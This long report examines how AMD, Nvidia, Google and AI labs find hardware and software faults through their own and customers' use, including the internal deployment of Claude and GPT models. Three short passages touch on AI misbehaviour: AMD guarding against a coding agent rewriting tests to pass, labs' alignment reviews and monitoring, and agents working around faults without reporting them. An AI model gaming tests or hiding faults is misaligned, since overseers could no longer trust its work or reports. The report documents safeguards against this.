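Zyphra, an AI company in San Francisco, needed a usable model. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained ZAYA1-base on MI300X chips connected by AMD's network cards. The model has 8.3 billion parameters but uses only about 760 million for each token. It performed about as well as the established models Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. Some of the paper's authors work for AMD or for IBM, which hosted the cluster, but they openly describe what went wrong.

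Network connections regularly failed and reset themselves, which typically froze the whole run for one to three minutes and could crash it. Zyphra made its software wait longer before giving up. About once a week, the model's error rate jumped for no obvious reason. Zyphra handled these jumps by automatically restarting the run from an earlier saved copy, until it traced them to a single faulty GPU that was corrupting data without reporting an error.

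A small team would probably never have seen the corruption. Zyphra's cluster had 1,536 GPUs, according to an AMD case study. If one GPU in 1,536 has this fault, a team with 32 GPUs has only about a 2% chance of having a faulty one. A cluster of 65,536 would have about 43, and if each corrupted data once a week, a run would have about six corruptions a day. This rate is uncertain because it is based on one faulty chip, but the calculation shows why AMD can't learn everything about a large cluster from measurements on a small one.

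A year after SemiAnalysis complained that customers had to spend hours tuning AMD's matrix routines, Zyphra was still tuning them. It tested many matrix sizes and built tables the software could use to pick the fastest routine from rocBLAS or hipBLASLt for each. For one common operation, Zyphra tried a routine from another library, but it was so slow that Zyphra wrote its own.

The experience sounds smoother in the AMD case study, where Beren Millidge, Zyphra's chief scientist, reports "zero problems with the AMD networking stack" and many uninterrupted 48-hour runs. But Millidge also co-wrote the paper that lists the network failures. The two accounts may describe different periods, or Millidge may not count failures that Zyphra's software handles automatically. Either way, an engineer planning a similar run will learn more from the paper.

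Zyphra's success is also weak evidence of how well AMD's chips handle models of other shapes, because Zyphra chose ZAYA1's dimensions to suit the MI300X. Each MI300X has 192 GB of memory, so Zyphra could do most of the training without splitting the model across GPUs, whereas developers of much larger models must split theirs. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which covers the finished model, leaves larger models and other ways of dividing the work to future research.

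### MLPerf as a public test

MLPerf Training is a public benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. SemiAnalysis had urged AMD to take part, arguing that even a poor result would help AMD begin to improve. AMD submitted its first results in June 2025.

A year later, AMD submitted its first results from more than one node. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes one run on 64 GPUs and another, with the cloud company Oracle, on 512. Both trained FLUX.1, a model that generates images. AMD's language-model results still came from single nodes of eight GPUs, where its MI355X chip performed within about 5% or 6% of Nvidia's B200.

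The quality target can reveal faults that a measure of operations per second would miss. AMD wanted to fine-tune Llama 2 70B (train it further for a particular task) using 4-bit arithmetic, which is very fast. But the model never reached the required quality that way, so AMD's engineers switched to 8-bit arithmetic partway through.

MLPerf also let other companies check whether they could match AMD's performance. AMD (2026) reports that ten partners, including Dell and Oracle, submitted results on its chips, and that the partners' results were within 6% of its own on both language-model tests. This is good evidence that the performance doesn't depend on a private build in AMD's laboratory. AMD is less careful about scale in the announcement, where it says that the 512-GPU run matched Nvidia's largest MLPerf Training submission. AMD's engineers claim only that it equaled the largest run of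 that benchmark in that round, and Nvidia had previously submitted a result from more than 11,000 H100s.

MLPerf can't replace everyday use, because companies know the tasks in advance and can spend months tuning their systems for them. SemiAnalysis noted that they often use settings no ordinary customer would choose.

### Unstable clusters in 2026

By July 2026, SemiAnalysis had become much more optimistic about AMD. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) praises AMD's faster progress on software and gives it "a great chance of success" against Nvidia. But it also reports that AMD's engineers complained most about a lack of stable GPU clusters for development and testing.

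The shortage had set back AMD's work on vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. AMD was adding gating tests, which block a code change until it passes. It had aimed to reach at least 90% of Nvidia's level of gating by AMD's annual event that month. Then AMD's leaders began moving clusters from the vLLM team to other uses, and progress reversed sharply.

The loss matters because a test that doesn't block changes is easy to ignore. Suppose a developer makes a change that works on Nvidia's chips but breaks vLLM on AMD's. A gating test would force the developer to fix it before anyone else receives the change. Without one, AMD's engineers have to find the fault later, among all the changes made since. But a gating test on an unreliable cluster can hold up everyone's work needlessly, so AMD can't just make its existing tests mandatory.

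AMD expected 2,000 more GPUs that month and another 6,000 later in the year. Shan and colleagues thought this would still leave AMD with less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for internal development. AI agents were adding to the demand, since an engineer might have dozens of them writing code at once, each needing GPUs to test its work. AMD also uses an agent to write fast routines for its chips, and it added an option to discard any changes the agent makes to the test files, so that the agent can't pass by rewriting the test.

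Outsiders were still finding serious faults. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX, which checks the accuracy of models as well as their speed. Until March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero on grade-school math problems when SemiAnalysis ran it across several AMD servers with a particular way of dividing up the attention work. Without that division, it scored above 95%. AMD has since fixed the fault.

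Faults like this are hard to test for because each feature may work on its own and fail only when combined with another. Ten features that a user can switch on or off allow 1,024 combinations, before counting different models and chips.

Another fault was still unresolved in July. In one setup, DeepSeek-R1's score on the math problems fell from about 94% to 80% when the system handled exactly 64 requests at a time. AMD blamed rare numerical problems that arise only at that number of requests and declined to prioritize a fix. An employee trying out a chatbot alone would never encounter this fault, and even a busy office might not, unless it happened to send 64 requests at once.

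### The models Nvidia trains

Nvidia has been training its own language models since 2021. Its current family, Nemotron, includes models for reasoning, images, speech and search, which Nvidia releases for others to use. More than 500 technical staff work on Nemotron, according to Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*.

Nvidia spends money on Nemotron even though it sells chips to other model developers. Kari Briski, whose team at Nvidia includes the project, told Big Technology that the company has to understand how to train and run models at scale. What it learns then informs the design of its GPUs, storage and networks. In a September 2025 briefing transcribed by NVIDIA (2025), Catanzaro, a vice president who helps lead the project, similarly said that designing hardware and software raises many questions about how AI works, and that Nvidia can answer them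 better because it builds Nemotron.

Nvidia uses dogfooding partly to decide what to build. Years before customers receive a chip, its designer has to choose how much memory it should have and how fast it should exchange data with other chips. A team that has just trained a large model knows which of these slowed the training. Nvidia's *Nemotron's Open Secret* says that training its own models shapes the company's plans for everything from chip designs to low-level routines.

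These are Nvidia's own descriptions, and they don't identify any specific fault that Nemotron revealed or design that it changed. Tests by SemiAnalysis offer some indirect evidence. In five months, SemiAnalysis encountered no bugs specific to Nvidia, and Nvidia needed to assign only one engineer to help. But outsiders also use Nvidia's chips far more. Patel and colleagues say four million external developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The maintainers of vLLM developed it mainly on Nvidia's chips, and helped AMD adapt it only once the Nvidia version was stable. With that many people looking for faults, Nvidia's software might have been reliable even without Nemotron.

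Nvidia says its researchers design Nemotron models for speed from the start, so they may avoid the kinds of model its chips handle badly and miss those weaknesses. Customers with unusual designs would then have to find them on their own.

### When a customer does the testing

A chip maker can get some of the benefits of dogfooding from a large customer. Meta is the lead maintainer of PyTorch and uses it to train its own models. When part of PyTorch fails, Meta's engineers lose time, so they have a strong reason to fix it. As a result, Patel and colleagues observed, PyTorch tends to work well in the parts Meta uses and to have many bugs in the rest.

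This helped Nvidia much more than AMD. In 2024, Meta ran models on AMD's MI300X, using routines its engineers had written by hand, but did not train its production language models on it. That August, Meta's PyTorch team released FlexAttention, which lets developers create new kinds of attention without spending weeks writing their own routines. It worked immediately on Nvidia's chips, but had numerous bugs on the MI300X until December, including some that prevented models from training properly.

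Code written for one company's chips can also contain assumptions that are wrong for another's. AMD's MI300X uses a different 8-bit number format from Nvidia's, with a different maximum value. According to PyTorch, some of its training tools had Nvidia's format written directly into them, and developers had to change the tools to detect which chip they were running on. Training on Nvidia's chips would not have exposed this problem.

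SemiAnalysis therefore advised AMD to persuade Meta to train a small version of its next Llama model on AMD's chips. This would have given AMD an experienced team that had a real model to finish and could fix PyTorch itself. But customers who find too many faults may leave. Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X because of unreliable memory and poor software, according to Shan and colleagues. It skipped the next two chips before agreeing to use the MI455X.

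AMD now has several large customers whose use of its chips could help it. Meta (2026) announced in February that it would install up to six gigawatts' worth of AMD's GPUs and work with AMD on software. Anthropic has said it will use two gigawatts' worth. Its head of compute, Tom Brown, described using Claude over a weekend to get Anthropic's inference software working on AMD's hardware.

Even a very large customer tests only what it needs. Most of Meta's MI455X orders are for a special version with half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks, according to Shan and colleagues. Meta plans to use it for recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on its apps. Meta's use may help AMD find faults in the parts the two versions share, but a company that wants to train a large language model on the full chip will still need AMD or someone else to have tried that first.

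## Companies that design chips for their own workloads

AMD and Nvidia design chips to sell, then train models on them partly to find out how the chips behave. Google instead designed a chip to run its existing services, which needed an enormous amount of computation, and only later offered it to customers. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Huawei have also designed AI chips for their own work, though some of them have trained their best-known models on Nvidia chips.

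### How voice search led to the TPU

Google had considered special-purpose chips since 2006, but the few programs suited to them could run almost for free on its data centers' spare capacity. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces the decision to build one to a 2013 projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would need twice as many data centers to recognize their speech. Google began a rush project to build a chip for inference and aimed for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. Within 15 months, it had designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and installed it in its data centers.

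Six programs already in production made up 95% of the work of Google's TPU, and Jouppi and colleagues used them as their benchmark. They included part of Google Translate, the search-ranking system RankBrain, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Google therefore had a nearly complete account of how the chip would be used, or what John Musa called an operational profile. Convolutional networks, which are mainly for images, made up only 5% of Google's load, although most other chip designers were trying to speed them up.

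People were waiting for the programs' answers, so the slowest 1% of responses mattered more than the average. This suited the TPU's unusual design, which had no caches or other features that raise average speed but make timing less predictable. The TPU did its arithmetic mainly in 8-bit integers, which are usually precise enough for inference. On the six programs, it was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the Intel processor and Nvidia GPU that Google was using at the time.

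The benchmark also exposed a weakness. In four of the six programs, the TPU's speed depended on how fast it could fetch data from memory, which was 34 gigabytes per second. Google used a faster kind of memory in the second TPU, which raised the rate to 700 gigabytes per second (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). Nvidia's accounts of building its own models contain no example this specific.

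A chip takes two or three years to design, manufacture and install, so the workload it was designed for may have changed by the time it is in use. Recurrent networks, which process text or speech one step at a time, fell from 29% of the workload on Google's TPUs in 2016 to below 0.5% by 2026. Transformers, which today's language models are built on, made up 74% by then, although nobody had published the idea when Google designed its first two TPUs.

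The TPU remained useful after the change because both kinds of network consist largely of matrix multiplication. Google also found new uses for existing parts, such as the SparseCore, a processor that takes up about 5% of the chip and originally handled the large lookup tables in recommendation models. It now also helps combine results from many chips while the main processors work on a Transformer.

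### Which companies train on their own chips

Google trains and serves its main models on TPUs. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several clusters, or pods, of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data center, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* also list TPUs as the training hardware, as does Google DeepMind (2026) for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a robotics model it released in July. Gupta and Krishnan (2025), two Google engineers, wrote that Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, handled both training and inference for models such as Gemini. In November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) still listed training and serving Gemini among the TPU's uses.

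Amazon reported in December 2024 that it had trained its first Nova models on both its own Trainium chips and Nvidia's A100s and H100s, but it did not disclose how it split the work. Trainium's most demanding user may be Anthropic, an Amazon customer. In October 2025, Amazon announced that Anthropic was using Project Rainier, a cluster with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, for Claude.

Microsoft announced in August 2025 that it had trained MAI-1-preview, a language model of its own, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100s. In January 2026 it introduced Maia 200, a chip it had designed for inference. Microsoft planned to use the chip to serve models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and to generate training data for its own future models.

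Meta trained Llama 4 on Nvidia H100s. It initially designed its MTIA chips for the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. In March 2026, it said a newer version, the MTIA 300, was training these systems and later versions would mainly run generative models.

Huawei trains its leading models on its own chips. In April 2025, its researchers described training Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. A month later, they described training a 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000.

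| Company | Chip | Own workload | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Trains and serves Gemini | Jouppi and colleagues; Gemini model cards; Vahdat | 2025 to November 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium | Trained the first Nova models partly on Trainium and partly on Nvidia GPUs; split undisclosed | Amazon's technical report on Nova | December 2024 |
| Microsoft | Maia | Serves models; trained MAI-1-preview on Nvidia GPUs; share of serving done on Maia undisclosed | Microsoft's announcements | August 2025 and January 2026 |
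| Meta | MTIA | Trains and serves recommendation models; trained Llama 4 on Nvidia GPUs | Meta's Llama 4 model card and MTIA announcement | April 2025 and March 2026 |
| Huawei | Ascend | Trains Pangu | Huawei's technical papers on Pangu | April and May 2025 |

A company can change chips from one model to the next, so each row holds only for the dates shown.

### Long runs on thousands of chips

A company that trains large models on its own chips has a reason, which AMD long lacked, to keep thousands of them working on one job for months. Google measures the result as goodput, the share of a system's normal training progress that remains after time lost to failures and recovery. Goodput was 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, a later and larger run. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives a target of over 97% for the TPU 8t, a training chip that Google announced in April 2026.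 In a 30-day run, a rise from 93% to 97% would save a little more than a day.

Large clusters have problems that a single server doesn't. An Ironwood pod has 9,216 TPUs and 2,304 ordinary computers that feed them data. If each computer worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, all of them would be working only about 10% of the time. Google therefore connects groups of 64 TPUs through optical switches, so it can swap out a group that contains a broken machine. A pod can run four jobs of 2,048 TPUs each and have 16 groups to spare.

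The switches also solved a problem Google had with an earlier generation, the TPU v3. Nobody could use a pod until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late component delayed the rest. With the switches, each group of chips can start work as soon as it is ready.

Real workloads also expose faulty chips that tests miss. Google, like Zyphra, has had chips that corrupt data without reporting an error. Its engineers built a self-test into Ironwood that can be run in both the factory and the data center, and it sends prepared patterns through the chip's matrix unit. But some errors occur only at a certain voltage or temperature, or with certain data, and a prepared test may not reproduce those conditions.

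Ironwood therefore also checks some of its calculations during normal use. Its vector unit, which does most of the arithmetic other than matrix multiplication, processes many numbers at once in separate lanes. When the unit is idle, it repeats a random sample of operations in a neighboring lane. If the answers differ, something is wrong with the chip. According to Jouppi and colleagues, this has consistently caught defective chips that every other screening method missed.

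This is good evidence that real use adds something to formal testing, even when the tester is as well equipped as Google. It also shows how to detect faults without depending on people to notice them. Engineers who see only the model's output will almost never notice silent corruption, so r in the detection formula is close to zero. An automatic comparison can raise it.

Google's chip and model teams work together, so its own models also get a thorough test. Vahdat explains that Google designed the TPU 8t and its inference counterpart, the TPU 8i, with Google DeepMind. They sized the 8i's on-chip memory for the data that a reasoning model keeps about the conversation so far. Jouppi and colleagues consider it an advantage that Google's models are already tuned when a new TPU appears, while outside developers can't start tuning theirs until its release.

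The more closely Google fits a chip to its own models, the less its use of that chip shows about how other models would run on it. Google may be planning an even closer fit. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (July 2026) described a chip aimed at Gemini in particular. Even if such a chip ran Gemini for years without a fault, that would be weak evidence of how well it could run a competitor's model.

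### Why PyTorch ran badly on TPUs

Many outsiders found the TPU's software hard to use even while Google was training Gemini on TPUs. Google's researchers mostly use JAX, a training framework that Google developed and tuned the TPU for. TechInformed's *Google moves to make TPUs feel native to PyTorch* explains that many customers write their models in PyTorch.

Since 2020, Google had offered PyTorch/XLA, a way to run PyTorch on TPUs. According to PyTorch's documentation, users needed "only minimal changes", but Reuters found that many teams still had to do significant extra engineering. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists the reasons. PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so a developer can stop at any line and inspect the values. PyTorch/XLA instead collected operations and compiled them together. Users had to mark which parts of their code to compile,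 then wait a long time for the compiler. PyTorch/XLA also lagged behind PyTorch's newer methods for dividing a model among many chips.

Another problem was that PyTorch/XLA required every process to run the same program. PyTorch users training on several chips often have one process do a little extra, such as writing a log, and they had to find and remove these differences, as Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) explain in *TorchTPU*. Google researchers working in JAX would have had no reason to run into this problem, no matter how many Gemini models the company trained.

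In mid-2025, Google began to build a replacement, TorchTPU, with Meta's PyTorch team. A developer should be able to move a model from an Nvidia GPU to a TPU by changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the code. To see how close they were, the developers downloaded 4,315 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and tried to run them all. van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026) presented the results in a conference talk, also called *TorchTPU*:

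- 2,968 models, or 69%, ran on both an ordinary processor and a TPU.
- 289 needed operations that TorchTPU didn't yet support.
- 19 failed because of bugs in the software.
- The remaining 1,039 failed because of problems with the script, the system or the model itself.

The 289 failures came from 14 missing operations and the 19 from five bugs, so a short list of repairs could help hundreds of models. If the other 1,039 failures had nothing to do with TorchTPU, it ran 91% of the models that could have worked. Google's own use could hardly have produced the list of repairs, because the list depended on models that Google hadn't written.

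Google released TorchTPU's code on October 20, 2026. By then, Simpson reports, its developers had checked that the 5,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models ran without special changes, and some of Google's largest cloud customers were using TorchTPU in production. That week, Amazon opened a public test of TorchNeuron, its own PyTorch software for Trainium chips, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026).

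The 5,000 models are a much better sample of outside use than Gemini, but they are finished, popular models. A small lab with an unusual new model design may still be the first to try it on a TPU.

A model that runs on a TPU may still run slowly. Basile and colleagues often see models that divide their attention calculations into pieces 64 numbers wide, but current TPUs are most efficient with widths of 128 or 256. Ironwood's matrix units are 256 wide, so a piece of 64 fills only a quarter of that width. The developer can redesign the model, but that takes far more work than changing one word, and a trained model may need retraining.

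Google has also tested TorchTPU at scale, though not in the way it has tested JAX. In one test, van Greunen and colleagues increased the number of TPUs from 8 to 256, and a small Llama model trained almost 32 times as fast. The test lasted ten training steps and used random data, so it could measure speed but not whether a model would still be learning properly after two months. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) that Google has since tried training on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips.

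In an outside test from September 2026, Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B, a Chinese open model (SemiAnalysis, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, 2026). Google had chosen to get that model working well first on the new software and planned to move on to others, so a customer with a different model may not get the same result.

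Small customers, such as a university group with eight TPUs and an unusual model, are likely to wait longest for help because they have much less influence than large ones. Vahdat says TPUs have nearly 100 customers, while millions of developers use Nvidia's platform. The largest TPU customer, Anthropic, has committed to more than a million of the chips, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use more of them than Google DeepMind by 2029. A customer that size can get Google's engineers to look at a problem, and its work also tests TPUs in ways that Google's own use doesn't. In 2025, for example, a fault in the TPU's compiler affected Claude.

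### When a company trains on a rival's chip

A company can design a good inference chip and still train its best model on Nvidia's chips. Google bought GPUs for training while it was building the first TPU. The TPU worked well, but Google had designed it for inference with 8-bit integers, and almost everyone trained models with floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range. Similarly, Microsoft's use of H100s to train MAI-1-preview is not evidence of how well the Maia 200 does inference.

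A company may also have too few of its own chips, particularly if it sells them. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* that by July 2026, Google's cloud business had a $514 billion order backlog and investors wanted to know how the company divided its TPUs. When Google rents out a TPU, it can't use that chip for Gemini. If Google trained a model on Nvidia GPUs to leave more TPUs for customers, that would be a sign of demand for the TPU.

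A team that is ready to train in March also won't wait for a chip due in September, and it won't want to risk its most important model on a chip that arrived last week. Moving code to a new chip takes a lot of work, too. TorchTPU took more than a year to reach public release, even though the people who design TPUs and the people who maintain PyTorch worked on it together. A company whose researchers have spent years writing code for Nvidia's chips could reasonably decide to finish its current model before switching.

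Companies sometimes buy another maker's chips because their own work badly. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta had abandoned an early in-house inference chip after it performed poorly in a small trial, and had ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022. This case is easier to interpret than most. Meta had working chips and tested them on inference, the task they were designed for, before giving up, so explanations that don't fault the chip don't fit well.

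If a company doesn't say why it trained a model on Nvidia's chips instead of its own, its next few decisions are more informative than the first. A shortage or delay should stop affecting the choice after a model or two. If the company has plenty of its own training chips, has already moved its code to them, and still uses Nvidia for every important run, a defect in its chips becomes a much more likely explanation. Smaller runs are also evidence, because a company that trusts its chip will usually train less important models on it first.

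A company may use its own chip because it has no alternative, so that use doesn't prove the chip is good. Huawei trained its Pangu models on its own Ascend chips, but US export controls prevent it from buying Nvidia's best chips. Training Pangu showed that Ascend can handle a large model, but not that Huawei would choose Ascend in an open market. Huawei's researchers also used simulations to pick dimensions for Pangu Ultra MoE that would suit Ascend, so the model was an easier test than one designed elsewhere.

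The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had built its earlier models on Nvidia's chips, had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference.

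## How AI labs put unreleased models into staff work

An AI lab can put a model to work as soon as training produces a usable copy, while a chip maker has to wait for the factory before anyone can try a new chip. Internal deployment means making a model available for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it.

### From checkpoint to release

While a model trains, the lab regularly saves copies of it, called checkpoints. When a checkpoint seems useful, a small team usually tries it first. If it does well, the lab gives more employees access, collects their complaints, and decides whether to release the model, train it further or drop it.

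In February 2026, Anthropic added an alignment review before internal use. It spent 24 hours checking an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for signs that the model might act against its developers' intentions, then opened it to employees on February 24. Anthropic describes the review in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, limits and risks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which covers GPT-6 Astra, lists a similar check, a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use. This evaluation works like a gating test, but it holds back a whole model instead of a code change.

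A one-day review can look for kinds of misbehavior the lab already knows about, but employees may run into others. Anthropic's card draws on employees' casual reports from this pilot use and on automated monitoring of it, in which software searches records of the model's work. The monitoring can catch faults that employees miss, which raises r in the detection formula.

A lab may also hold a model back. Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026. In August, The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* relayed a Bloomberg report that the model's coding had fallen short of internal goals and that a change to its training data had brought disappointing results. Google eventually dropped that version, according to 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company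 delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks because it wanted stronger protections against misuse and unauthorized actions.

Labs can release a model in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

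### How features reach Claude Code's customers

Claude Code began as a tool for Anthropic's own engineers. Its creator, Boris Cherny, wrote a first code change at Anthropic by hand, but a manager rejected it and told Cherny to use an experimental internal coding tool instead. That tool took minutes to answer and Cherny had to correct the result, but it mostly worked. Cherny later built a lighter version.

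In an interview for Every's *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* (2025), Cherny and Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, explained how they test it. Wu said that 70% or 80% of Anthropic's technical employees used Claude Code every day. The team gives them each new feature and watches a feedback channel, which gets a post about every five minutes. The team quickly learns from the posts whether people like a feature, whether it has bugs, and whether to "unship" (remove) it. Employees call this "antfooding" because they call themselves "ants".

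A hundred posts a day is far more than the few thumbs clicks that Google's developers gave Cider Chat. That count isn't enough to calculate r, though, which depends on how many sessions and faults produced the posts, and some posts are presumably praise or suggestions. Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025) points out that the team can also walk around the office and watch hundreds of engineers at work. Someone watching has the same role as the experimenter in Nielsen and Landauer's user tests, and can spot a problem that the user has stopped noticing.

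By July 2026, the team had a numerical test for new features. Wu described it to the programmer Simon Willison in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). Each feature goes to everyone at Anthropic and to some early customers who are willing to be blunt. Before the team releases it more widely, it has to reach a set number of active users and a set level of retention (how many people keep using it). Wu had earlier told the newsletter writer Peter Yang that a good feature is one that internal users and beta customers take up without prompting.

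Retention is a useful measure because it shows what people do, even if they don't file reports. It can also show that people use features the team saw no need for. Wu never saw the need for remote control, which lets someone direct a session on their computer from a phone. Once it was available, Wu kept meeting people who plugged in their laptops at night and went on working from the couch.

But retention measures a feature's usefulness better than its reliability. People will keep using a feature that saves them an hour a day even if it damages a file once in a thousand sessions. Retention might also be low for a feature that helps only companies with complicated permission rules, because Anthropic's engineers would have little reason to return to it. Early customers may help with that if they include such companies. Several regressions in Claude Code still reached customers despite this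 process.

Staff and customers may also be using different software. The team had rewritten Bun, the program that runs Claude Code, in another programming language. When Willison asked whether Claude Code used the new version, Thariq Shihipar, a member of the team, answered only that it did internally. Willison later noticed that it had apparently been in the customers' version since June 17. A team needs to know which version customers have to judge how much its own use has tested.

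The instructions that Claude Code gives a model change too. In 2025, Cherny deleted about 2,000 tokens of instructions because Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike Opus 4.1, didn't need them. By July 2026, the team had cut the instructions by 80% for its newest models and kept the full text for older ones. Employees who always use the newest model therefore aren't testing the version of the harness that customers get with an older or cheaper model.

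### How long staff have a model before customers

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned, and that its staff had been using it for support, sales, content moderation and programming. Staff therefore probably had at most about six months to use the model in something like its final form.

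Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, 2026. Six weeks later, on April 7, it released the model only to partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to an outside *Overview* of the model's system card, this was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without releasing it generally.

How long OpenAI staff used GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, 2026, is less certain. Three days after the release, Willison (2026) pointed to an OpenAI chart of how much its researchers spent on AI. The median stayed around $150 to $165 a day into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess was that employees gained access to Astra in late July, which would have given them five or six weeks with it before the release.

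That guess is plausible, but other explanations could fit. OpenAI calculates spending at the prices it charges outside developers, so the figure would also rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model for the same amount of work. Staff certainly had Astra before customers did. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, calling it probably the company's biggest competitive advantage during that time.

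The detection formula uses the number of sessions, and staff now complete many more each week, which helps make up for a period of six weeks rather than six months. A short period is a problem mainly for faults that develop slowly, such as an agent's notes becoming less accurate over several months, and for tasks that come up once a quarter.

Running more sessions does less to uncover faults if people watch each session less closely. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic wrote that it had come to use the model "quite broadly, often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier ones. If staff ran 20 times as many sessions as they did with an older model, with the same average number of faults per session, there would be 20 times as many faults. But if staff noticed and reported only a tenth as large a share of them, they would report only twice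 as many.

### How much OpenAI's staff use its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on internal use. By mid-August, the median person in its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a tenth of the organization was using more than $7,000 a day. By comparison, Cherny and Wu mentioned in October 2025 that some Anthropic employees were spending over $1,000 a month on Claude Code.

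OpenAI also added up how long its researchers' agents ran. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for about 25 hours, or 3.1 such days. This measures running time, so it doesn't mean that the researchers got 3.1 times as much done. One agent running day and night would account for 24 of those hours, even if it made no progress. The researchers counted here include managers and people who build infrastructure.

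OpenAI had an AI system classify whether the agents succeeded at tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But in the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Excluding uncertain cases could make the success rates too high if tasks with a clear outcome are easier than the rest, or too low if they are the ones where failure is obvious.

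Those interventions, which a company can look up in its logs, are valuable for finding faults. Some will only be changes of plan, but others show when an employee saw the agent going wrong.

People at OpenAI now ask each other for help less often. Posts in one of its main technical support channels have fallen, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents are good at solving such problems. But the engineers who maintain a system may also no longer hear about a fault that affects many people, if each person's agent works around it without reporting it.

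Use has spread well beyond researchers. In September 2025, *Building OpenAI with OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025) began a series on how the company uses its own technology. It described five internal tools, including one that turns contracts into searchable data for the finance team and one that answers questions from potential customers. These tools test OpenAI's models on office work, but customers don't get the tools themselves, so a fault in one may never affect anyone else.

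OpenAI's office staff have since moved to Codex, which customers can also use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that until August 2025, the average employee produced less than 10% of their tokens with Codex and used ChatGPT for nearly everything else. By June 2026, Codex's share was over 85%. Engineers had switched by December, and legal, finance and recruiting staff followed around April. More than a quarter of what business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, so a company testing Codex on legal work can't assume that its lawyers use it only for contracts.

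OpenAI's internal usage totals depend heavily on a few people. Codex produces 99.8% of the output tokens that staff generate in a week, but 85% of the average employee's, because Codex users generate far more tokens than people who mostly chat. The heaviest 1% of users regularly run more than 60 hours of agent work a day. A fault that these users never encounter could therefore be rare in OpenAI's logs but common among its customers.

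### How far to trust what staff say

In August 2025, Anthropic asked its engineers and researchers how much of their work involved Claude and how much it had raised their productivity. On average, they said they used Claude for 59% of their work and were 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures a year earlier were 28% and 20%. They said they wouldn't otherwise have done about 27% of their work with Claude, such as building small, nice-to-have tools. More than half thought they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work to Claude.

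A few months later, for the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest users of Claude Code. Their median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%. The mean was 220% because a few people gave very high numbers. None of the 18 thought the model could fully do the job of a junior researcher. The higher productivity estimates aren't good evidence of improvement since the first survey, because the heaviest users of a tool are likely to be the people who find it most helpful.

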